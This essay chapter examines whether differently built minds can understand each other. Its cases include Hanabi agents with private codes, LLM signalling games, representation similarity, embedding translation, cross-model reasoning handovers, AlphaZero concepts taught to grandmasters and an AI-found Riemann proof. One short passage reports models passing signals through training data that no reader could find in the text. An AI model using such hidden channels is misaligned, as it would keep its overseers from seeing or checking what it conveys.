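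Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than their literal content. Suppose the table is empty and Alice points to one of Bob's cards and says "red". The card could be any number, but Alice is unlikely to use a token on a card that isn't useful yet, so it is probably the red 1 and Bob should play it.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on such inferences. For each card that someone played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. In one example, the hints left eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit, so the chance of failure was five in eight. In 425 games from a Hanabi website, people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. They failed 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent if they had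 always played the card that was safest on a literal reading. The website's community publishes its conventions, so a newcomer can learn them by reading.

### Private codes

Programs usually learn Hanabi through self-play, in which one program controls every player for a huge number of games and adjusts its neural network to raise the score. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents this way, differing only in their random starting values and some details of their networks. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other.

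The agents had invented private codes. One of them hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. For example, if the fifth colour is white and the first agent sees that its partner's first card is useless, it hints white, which truthfully identifies the partner's white cards. The partner then plays its second card. If that card is a blue 4 and the blue pile has only reached 1, the team loses a life. Two more mistakes like this end the game, even though each agent has followed its own code correctly and would have done well with a copy of itself.

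This is only a difference in conventions. Both agents know the rules, and one sentence would clear up the misunderstanding, but they have no way to say it within the game.

Hu and colleagues explained their remedy with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match only one time in nine. They do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. In Hanabi, the five colours are like the nine identical levers. Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the colours separately for each partner during training, so a code tied to a particular colour stopped working.

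This method, called other-play, raised the average score between strangers from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable. The agents' scores with their own partners barely changed. Some codes survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours does not prevent.

Twenty members of a board-game club also scored higher with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, than with an agent trained by ordinary self-play, averaging 9.15. Fukushima and colleagues found a similar effect in older games between people and three hand-written programs. Going by only the literal content of the hints, the cards people played were about equally risky with all three programs. But 34.4 per cent of those plays failed with the program that did not account for how a person would interpret its hints,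 and as few as 14.4 per cent failed with one that did.

### How the codes disappeared

By 2025, a simple change to training had nearly eliminated the problem in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used ordinary self-play but gave the agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training. After training, the agents always made the move to which they assigned the highest probability. The table gives their average scores with their own training partners and with separately trained agents.

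| Players | Small bonus, own partners | Small bonus, strangers | Large bonus, own partners | Large bonus, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, four agents that each played nearly perfectly with their own partners scored less than half a point when they played together. With the large bonus, agents that had never played together did almost as well as established partners. This is probably because a private code helps little if the partner often ignores it at random, so the agents have less incentive to develop one. Forkel and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same strategy from any starting point.

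Agents can also share elaborate conventions with strangers. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method that works in levels. At the first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, which leaves only their literal content. At the second level, it assumes that its partner plays like a first-level agent, and so on. Fukushima and colleagues found that first-level agents failed only 1.6 points less often than a literal reading predicts, but agents at the fifth level, the highest tested, failed 21.7 points less often, which is close to the figure for people. In Forkel and colleagues' version, sixth-level agents scored 24.35 with their own partners and 24.30 with strangers. Each agent had worked out its conventions alone, but from the same starting point as the others.

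In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues could remove the private codes only with a bonus so large that the agents no longer learned to play well. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used the same game to test whether separately trained agents cooperate less well when their designs differ. They trained other-play agents in 22 versions, changing the type of network and details of the learning procedure, and kept the eleven versions that produced competent players. These agents averaged 4.89 points with separately trained partners of the same design and 4.85 with partners of a different design. Within this range of designs, the misunderstandings came from chance events in training.

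These agents can only play Hanabi, so their equal skill is much narrower than comparable capability as we defined it. Within the game, though, they are a clear case of equals who fail to understand each other. Better training prevents this failure, but only if both agents have had it before they play together.

### Learning a stranger's code

An agent that meets a stranger with a private code can also try to learn the code. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues let trained Hanabi agents keep learning with a new partner whose play stayed fixed. The agents needed millions of games to adapt. At twenty minutes a game, one million games would take a person 38 years of nonstop play. Off-belief agents, which do so well with each other, started badly with partners trained by other methods and at first adapted no faster than some much simpler agents.

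Nekoei and colleagues attributed the slowness to the agents' training, which had not taught them to adapt quickly. Training does seem to improve how well agents adapt to a stranger. *ConventionPlay* (2026) reports tests in a much simpler game, in which two players score by settling on the same convention. Most of the agents matched their partner's convention within three moves. A new kind of agent took three to six, because it first checked whether its partner was capable of a better convention. In a harder game, some pairs got stuck because each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to commit. The first game is too small to show that an agent could learn a Hanabi code in six moves.

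Language models have read a great deal of human writing, probably including advice about Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them. The best averaged about 15 points, well below specialised agents and experienced human players. But teams of different models scored between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with copies of themselves. Nothing like the collapse from 24 points to 2 occurred. This may be because the models had learned the same conventions from people, or because they played too simply to have many conventions that could clash.

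### A light for cat or a light for dog

Language models are much closer to general reasoners than Hanabi agents are, but they can still misread each other badly. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game with a single signal. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to say which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off without losing any points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

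If Alice and Bob agreed beforehand on what the light meant, they would gain 10 points every time. Without an agreement, if each of them guesses a code, they will match about half the time and average zero points. Alice should therefore remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

In one game Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better. It chose "light on" for cat, reasoning that people usually match an action with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "light on" would naturally mean dog, and the pair lost 10 points. Both models understood the game and had the same concepts of cats, dogs and lights, but they chose opposite conventions. Neither allowed enough for the possibility that its partner found the other convention just as natural.

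More ability did not reliably fix this. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy, while several larger ones missed it. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2 had.

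A short written instruction worked better. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any signal that they could swap for an equivalent one, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine such games, the instruction reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games long enough for the players to work out a code, the models now played safe and never developed one. The instruction required no further training, but it relied on both models being able to read the same advice, so it could not help two strangers with no common language.

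### Do different models form the same picture of the world?

Two systems that agree on every signal might still think in different concepts. A neural network encodes each input as a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. These numbers are like coordinates on a map with thousands of dimensions, where things the network treats as similar lie close together. Two networks with similar maps probably have similar concepts.

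In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations become more alike. They suggested that this happens whether the networks learn from text, pictures or sound, because all of these reflect the same world. If the hypothesis is right, capable minds that learn about the same world should end up with much the same concepts.

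*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains how Huh and colleagues measured the similarity. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model encoded the pictures, and a language model, trained only on text, encoded the captions. For each picture, they listed the ten nearest other pictures on the vision model's map and the ten captions nearest to its own on the language model's map. The score is the average share of entries that match between the two lists. Identical maps would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with one pair of models, they got 0.135, so the two lists shared between one and two entries on average. This is about fourteen times the score expected by chance, but the maps are still very different.

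Koepke and colleagues argue that even this score overstates agreement, because two models may agree in a small collection only for lack of a better match. If the collection contains only two pictures of cars, both models will match one car with the other. With millions more pictures, the vision model's closest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues used a collection of 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, did not fall like this. Vision and language models seem to agree about broad categories, such as cars and birds, but to arrange the items within each category differently.

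They also found that newer and stronger language models no longer came closer to vision models, although the hypothesis predicts they should. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to the short, untidy captions from Wikipedia. With detailed captions written by people, those of the 21 language models that did better on a broad exam of general knowledge tended to have maps more like the vision model's, with a correlation of 0.66. Similarity scores rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that both work with pictures or both with text. But performance on school mathematics problems had no significant relation to similarity. This makes sense, since a model can learn about dogs and bridges from pictures, but not much about algebra. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether two minds could follow each other's proofs.

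A low score doesn't mean that two minds would fail to understand each other. A mechanic who sorts cars by their engines and a photographer who sorts them by how they look from the side would choose different nearest neighbours for almost every car, but each could easily explain the choice to the other. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It allowed several captions for a picture and several pictures for a caption, and found that vision and language models shared even some subtle distinctions that people make.

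Researchers disagree about whether more training would bring the maps together. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the mismatch is inherent in the data, so it should persist however large the models become. They link it to mistakes that systems combining vision and language make on tasks people find simple. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a more hopeful result for a training method in which a network learns to predict one view of a situation from another. Separately trained networks learn the same map, up to a rotation that changes the coordinates but not the distances, if pictures and texts show the same world and the training examples pair up the same states of it. A text network with 109 million adjustable numbers, trained this way,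 matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did.

These results can be reconciled. A caption usually leaves out most of what is in the picture, such as the angle of the light or the number of windows, so real captions and pictures don't fully meet the theorem's condition. A model can't learn from text what the writers never mentioned. If so, some of the difference between the models is in their concepts and comes from different experience. The way to reduce it is to give the models more experience in common, and making them bigger may not help much.

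### Translating without a dictionary

Two networks can also organize information in nearly the same way but use different coordinates. Search engines use text encoders, networks that turn each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Two encoders given the same sentence produce lists that look unrelated, and we learn nothing by comparing them directly.

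Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to translate between two encoders' lists of numbers without any matched pairs. Their program receives a set of lists from each encoder, produced from different texts, and has no access to the encoders. It learns to convert both sets into shared coordinates in which they have the same overall shape. Someone could similarly line up two unlabelled maps of Europe, one of them upside down, by matching their patterns of dense and empty regions.

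To check a translation, Jha and colleagues compared it with the list that the second encoder would have produced. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The translations scored highly even when the encoders differed in design, size and training texts. They also kept enough meaning to be a security risk, because a thief who stole only the numbers could learn sensitive facts about the original documents.

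These encoders differ much more in notation than in concepts, and a separately trained translator removes the barrier without changing either of them. Goldwasser and colleagues hoped that animal communication might be translated in a similar way, from recordings alone, but the encoders are a much easier case. They learned from text written by people, so their representations were likely to be similar. An encoder trained on the writings of creatures that live by smell might organize its representations quite differently.

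### Same answers, different neighbours

Nielsen and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can make almost identical predictions and still have very different internal representations. So even if two systems always give the same answers, they don't necessarily have the same concepts.

Suppose a network has three labels, "cat", "tiger" and "truck", and represents each label and each picture as an arrow on a flat sheet. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's arrow with each label's arrow. The label's score is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The probability of a label is proportional to e raised to its score.

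In the first network, the arrow for "tiger" is 30 degrees from the arrow for "cat", and the arrow for "truck" points the opposite way from "cat". In the second network, "tiger" and "truck" are swapped. Each network represents a picture of a cat with an arrow in the same direction as its arrow for "cat". If the length of the picture's arrow times the length of each label's arrow is 100, "cat" scores 100, the neighbouring label scores about 86.6, and the opposite label scores −100. The gap of 13.4 between the top two makes "cat" more than 600,000 times as likely as its neighbour. Both networks answer "cat" with a probability above 99.999 per cent, and they are just as confident about tigers and trucks. Longer arrows would make their predictions even more similar, but "cat" and "tiger" would still point in opposite directions in the second network.

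More training on the same pictures would hardly change this, because neither network has any noticeable errors left to correct. Blurring the pictures until the networks began to make mistakes would reveal the difference. The first would confuse cats with tigers, and the second would confuse cats with trucks. Someone who had seen only their correct answers could not have predicted these mistakes.

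The proof shows that such pairs are possible, but not that they are common. Networks trained on real photographs are likely to represent cats and tigers similarly, since both have fur and whiskers. The two networks in the example also still sort the world into the same three classes, so each one's concepts determine the other's, as the theorem on natural latents requires. A translator could match their labels after seeing one example of each class.

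### Finishing another model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so we can give one model's unfinished reasoning to another and ask it to continue. This comes closer than any card game to testing whether one mind can follow another's thought.

Early results suggested that models from different families struggle to continue each other's reasoning. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) tested Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models on mathematics problems. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the first quarter of the reasoning and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the rest, 36.16 per cent of the answers were right, compared with 60.80 per cent when the Llama model did all the reasoning. The paper suggests that each family relies on its own patterns of reasoning. But the Gemma model was much smaller, so it may have been too weak to finish the problems.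 Handovers from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also often failed, and because these models are much closer in size, this is better evidence that reasoning style matters.

*CoT-X* (2025) compared eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with one model writing the reasoning and another giving the answer. Reasoning transferred best within a family. It also transferred between families, but Qwen3 models made better use of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than DeepSeek-R1 models made of Qwen3's. This asymmetry looks more like a difference in how clearly each family writes, or how well it reads, than mutual unintelligibility.

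Even a successful handover may involve very little understanding. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), one model received longer and longer portions of another's reasoning. When it had to answer at once, it succeeded on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for schools, largely because the text it had received already contained the answer. When it could continue reasoning before answering, even part of the other model's reasoning improved its results on every set of problems. So the models could often build on each other's work, which is one part of understanding as we defined it. To test another part, an experimenter could plant a mistake in the reasoning and ask the second model to find it.

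The difficulty between families seems to come mostly from differences in style and lack of practice with them. These studies didn't test how much of it would disappear if the models were retrained on each other's reasoning. Models may also influence each other in ways that no reader could find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that some signals in training data carry over only between closely related models, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a particular method of training.

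### A word that means "one sentence"

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. They then adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until asking for an answer described by it reliably produced a single sentence.

Hewitt and colleagues next asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word. Some of its suggestions, such as "absence" and "no", were odd but just about understandable. Another, "lack", seemed to have nothing to do with one-sentence answers. They call a word like this a "machine-only synonym", meaning that it affects the model's behaviour in the same way as the new word although people see no connection between the two.

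Anyone can understand the concept of a one-sentence answer. People are puzzled by its link to the word "lack", so this is again closer to a difference in conventions than in concepts. If other models responded to "lack" in the same way, they would share with Gemma a convention that people don't have, perhaps because of some pattern in the text they all learned from.

The method could be more useful for a concept that people don't already have. Researchers could collect examples of something a model does that nobody can describe, train a new word for it, and ask the model to explain what the word means. The explanation might be as unhelpful as "lack", but researchers could test it by replacing the new word with it in a prompt and checking whether the model behaves the same way. Passing that test would show that the explanation works on the model. It would also help a person if they could use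 it to predict what the model will do with an example they haven't seen.

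## Could a superintelligence be unintelligible to humans?

People are better than the language model Gemma at most things, but they still can't explain why it links "lack" with one-sentence answers. A superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might puzzle us far more. Difference alone can stop two equally capable minds from understanding each other. A superintelligence would probably differ from us more than any two people differ from each other, and it would also reason faster and keep more in mind at once, so it should be harder for us to understand than any mind of equal ability.

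Superior ability, treated here as a second obstacle, could also help remove the first. A superintelligence could translate between its ideas and ours, as Dyson did for Feynman and Schwinger. It could learn our concepts from our books, work out which ones a particular reader knows, and notice where that reader gets lost. Two equals who share few assumptions might take centuries to find a common language, but the search is much shorter if one of them can learn the other's language without help.

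In the cases we have, failures of understanding between equals are also mostly temporary, as with Cayley's missing vocabulary and the private codes in Hanabi. The dispute over Mochizuki's proof has lasted much longer, probably because the proof has a gap. The two programs with secret keys need only each other's keys to understand each other. These cases give us little reason to expect that a superior mind would be permanently unintelligible to us.

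Teaching only works if the pupil can learn, though. Nobody has taught a chimpanzee what a prime number is, and a better teacher would probably have failed too. Whether a superintelligence could make itself understood to us therefore depends largely on whether we could learn the concepts it tried to teach.

The answer also depends on whether we want to understand a superintelligence's results, its reasons or its aims. Even with a chess program, we can understand some of these without the others. We can see that the program has won, and we know that it was trying to, but we may not know why it made its twentieth move.

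### Humans and chimpanzees

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six or seven million years ago, and our brains are now roughly three times as large as theirs. That difference was enough to put algebra, contracts and space flight beyond a chimpanzee's reach. If another difference of that size had an equally large effect, a superintelligence might have thoughts that it could never teach us.

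On the forum LessWrong, a user called DragonGod asked whether a superintelligence could have thoughts that humans could not understand, and doubted it. One person replied with an argument from evolution. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and all of civilisation falls within that time. So we built civilisation almost as soon as any species could, which suggests that we are about as stupid as a species can be and still build one. They compared us to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach, long before any animal was good at living on land.

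This is a good reason to expect minds much more capable than ours. But it leaves open whether they would have thoughts we couldn't grasp, or the same kinds of thoughts as ours but better and faster.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because a species can acquire abstract concepts only once. Humans have symbolic language and technology that each generation improves, and chimpanzees have neither. Going from no physics to a physics that predicts the motions of the planets was a bigger step than any later improvement in the predictions could be. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to a claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of "any abstract comprehension". We already have sciences of mind that apply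 to many possible minds, including some that would surpass us.

Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a civilisation that surrounds a star with computers. We can already calculate how much computing it could do before the star died. We also know that it would have to wait years for a reply from a similar civilisation at another star, whereas chimpanzees know nothing comparable about us.

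Hanson and Naam are right that we would know something about a superintelligence, but the knowledge they describe is very general. An engineer who knows thermodynamics can work out a limit on the efficiency of any steam engine without seeing it, and still have no idea why a particular engine keeps stopping. Similarly, we could know the limits of a superintelligence's computing power and still be unable to follow any of its arguments.

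Another of DragonGod's readers asked what part of the case a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant. A chimpanzee could not have made any of it, which is the difference Hanson has in mind. A better objection is that human language might seem able to express everything only because we can't conceive of what it leaves out. Similarly, people who can write every whole number, however large, might think that their number system is complete, but they can't write one half. Mathematicians have since added fractions, negative numbers, complex numbers and more, and nobody knows whether the list has an end. People can learn every extension of the number system found so far, but people also found them, so ideas that AI systems discover will be a fairer test.

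Someone else asked at what IQ a person becomes able to understand everything. If it isn't 70, 80 or 90, the ability should appear suddenly at some higher score. It would be odd if a person ten points below that score lacked the ability, while a person ten points above it only understood things faster. If the ability comes in degrees instead, another mind could have more of it than we do. DragonGod accepted that an AI with a larger working memory and many trains of thought at once might solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, but was not convinced that it could solve any that humans never would. In that case, humans could eventually understand the AI, but probably not within the lifetimes of people alive at the time.

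The chimpanzee comparison also conflates a gap in knowledge with a gap in the ability to learn. Vinding points out that much of our lead over chimpanzees came from culture, long after the first humans appeared. Early humans could presumably have learned modern science, but had nobody to teach them. A baby from 20,000 years ago raised in a modern family would probably learn algebra at school, while a chimpanzee raised in the same family would not. If a superintelligence's lead over us is like our lead over early humans, teaching could close it, even if that took a long time. We would be permanently unable to understand the superintelligence only if its lead were like the one we have over chimpanzees in the ability to learn.

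### Thoughts we may be unable to think

Some philosophers expect the human mind to have permanent limits, whether or not a superior mind ever exists. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we have some hope of solving, from mysteries, which are beyond us because of how our minds work. His usual example is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

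Chomsky infers that we have such limits too from how easily we learn some things. Children learn a language quickly from scattered examples because their brains favour some kinds of grammar over others. A mind without any such preferences would have too many possibilities to consider and would learn almost nothing. But favouring some ideas means neglecting others, so the structure that lets us learn also limits what we can learn. Jerry Fodor similarly concluded in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if our biology restricts which concepts we can form, there will be thoughts we are not equipped to think.

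This argument applies to any mind that learns well, including a superintelligence. Two equally capable minds with different preferences would have different blind spots, and a mind more capable than ours might miss something we find obvious.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that humans will never grasp what it is, though a differently built mind might do so easily. He argues that we can't find this property by introspection, which shows us only experiences, or by examining the brain, which shows us only cells and signals. Nor, he argues, can we infer it from what we see in the brain, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts.

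Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn has confused being unable to grasp something intuitively, as we grasp how a key turns a lock, with being unable to represent it in a theory. The first doesn't imply the second, and McGinn's argument supports at most the first.

A four-dimensional cube is a simple example of the difference. Nobody can picture one, but we can work out its properties. The number of corners doubles with each added dimension, from 4 for a square to 8 for an ordinary cube, so a four-dimensional cube has 16. If each side is 1 metre long, the distance between opposite corners is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 2 metres. Someone who knows this can correct a claim that the shape has 12 corners, and can work out what happens in five dimensions. By our definition, that person understands the reasoning,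 even though they can't imagine the shape. Similarly, scientists might be able to test and use a true theory of consciousness and still find it baffling that a brain feels anything.

Vlerick and Boudry therefore remove one common reason for thinking that we couldn't understand a superintelligence's ideas, namely that we couldn't picture them. But we could write an idea down and still be unable to reason with it, as the clerk in Searle's Chinese room shows.

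The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised another difficulty for McGinn. A monkey can't understand our questions about physics, let alone answer them, whereas we understand the question about consciousness quite well. If Dennett is right, the thoughts that are closed to us are probably answers to questions we can't ask. That would explain why nobody can give a convincing example. Like Nagel's nine-year-olds, we would also have no way of noticing what we lack.

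### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs have been better than people for decades, so chess allows a direct test of whether people can learn from a superior player. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and Vinding cites an estimate that perfect play would be rated about 3600. With that gap, Carlsen would score only about 1.6 points in a hundred games against a perfect player. But a beginner is rated around 300, so Carlsen's rating is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner's. Vinding takes this as evidence that the range of human ability is wide. However, ratings only measure who wins, and a player who always loses to a program might still understand why.

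AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, so the idea behind its move had probably appeared late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. Call the network's internal representation, a list of numbers, z⁺ for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ for the matching position in a rejected line. They searched for another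 list, v, as simple as possible, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means that we multiply the matching entries and add up the results. If v is (0, 1, 0), z⁺ is (3, 5, 1) and z⁻ is (4, 2, 1), the preferred position scores 5 and the rejected one scores 2. The list v then stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids.

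Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They used examples of it to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves, and kept the concept only if the training helped. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped about a quarter of the remaining concepts because these fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's.

The grandmasters had ratings between 2600 and 2800. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred move and continuation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

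| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Everyone improved, but nearly half of the gain came from one player. No comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with neural networks, which learned much more from examples of the right concept than from random positions.

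The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought a bishop straight to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained which of Black's plans the pawn move had spoiled and how White could attack the pawn, which takes much more than copying a move. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

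Another concept involved giving up material for more space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed an important queen move that followed it. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero had evaluated the rook as badly placed there. Finding the right move therefore did not always show full understanding. When the grandmasters chose a different move, they had often mentioned AlphaZero's in their comments first, so their wrong answers were not always complete failures.

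Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in when it considers an idea relevant. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero never learned these rules, and it will push pawns away from its own king if that works. One of the grandmasters called such a plan "not natural". Human players' habits are hard to break, but they are not a permanent barrier to understanding AlphaZero.

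The experiment shows that strong players can learn at least some of a superior player's concepts from a handful of examples. It provides little evidence about the 97.6 per cent of concepts that failed the first filter. Many of those were probably noise or applied only to a single position, but the filter would also have removed any idea that was too hard for the earlier version of AlphaZero. Chess positions are also small enough to see at a glance, unlike much else that a superintelligence might think about.

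### Checking a proof that nobody understands

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is a harder case, because computers verified it within a day, before anyone could explain it. They could do so because checking a step in Lean requires no knowledge of what the step is about. Suppose a proof has already established that if n is even then n² is even, and that n is even. Lean accepts the conclusion that n² is even because it follows from the form of those two statements. It would accept the same inference if we replaced "even" with a nonsense word.

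A small part of the program, the kernel, does this checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

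People still have to understand what the code claims to prove, as the mathematician James Maynard warned when the proof appeared, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The claim here is short. Riemann's zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly one half. A mathematician can compare that with a few lines of Lean and the definitions behind them. To trust the result, people need to understand the claim and the checker's rules, but not the 17 million lines in between.

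Many mathematicians were unhappy with this. Maksym Radziwiłł said that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Terence Tao compared the method to strip-mining and said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. Frank Calegari was more cheerful, telling his readers that proof and understanding are now clearly different things and that "the work on RH can begin", according to Hindustan Times.

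That work has gone quickly. The original code made the proof look much harder than it was. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he said three days later that this was a joke, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the site Techno-Science. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, someone could read the short version in 26 days, while the original would take sixteen years.

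Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has checked both the original and the short version by computer and is writing a guide for human readers with help from several AI systems. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft that derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes. The draft reduces this inequality to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them.

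Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein explains the basic argument in fifteen steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size, so that the two properties conflict. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The proof uses far more elaborate objects, but people can already say roughly what they are for.

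On 2 December, Holtz (2026) went further in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, with a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It leaves out the derivation of one arithmetic estimate. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, some Fields Medalists are beginning to understand the proof. Two other written versions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI systems did much of the writing and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

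The situation somewhat resembles the one Project LANA reached with Mochizuki's theory, in that readers can describe the plan and identify what they can't yet explain. But with the Riemann hypothesis, every step they can't explain is in the Lean code and a computer has checked it, so they know there is something to understand. Readers have made this progress in under two weeks, and no one has yet found an idea that seems impossible for them to understand. It is too early to say whether the rest will take months or decades.

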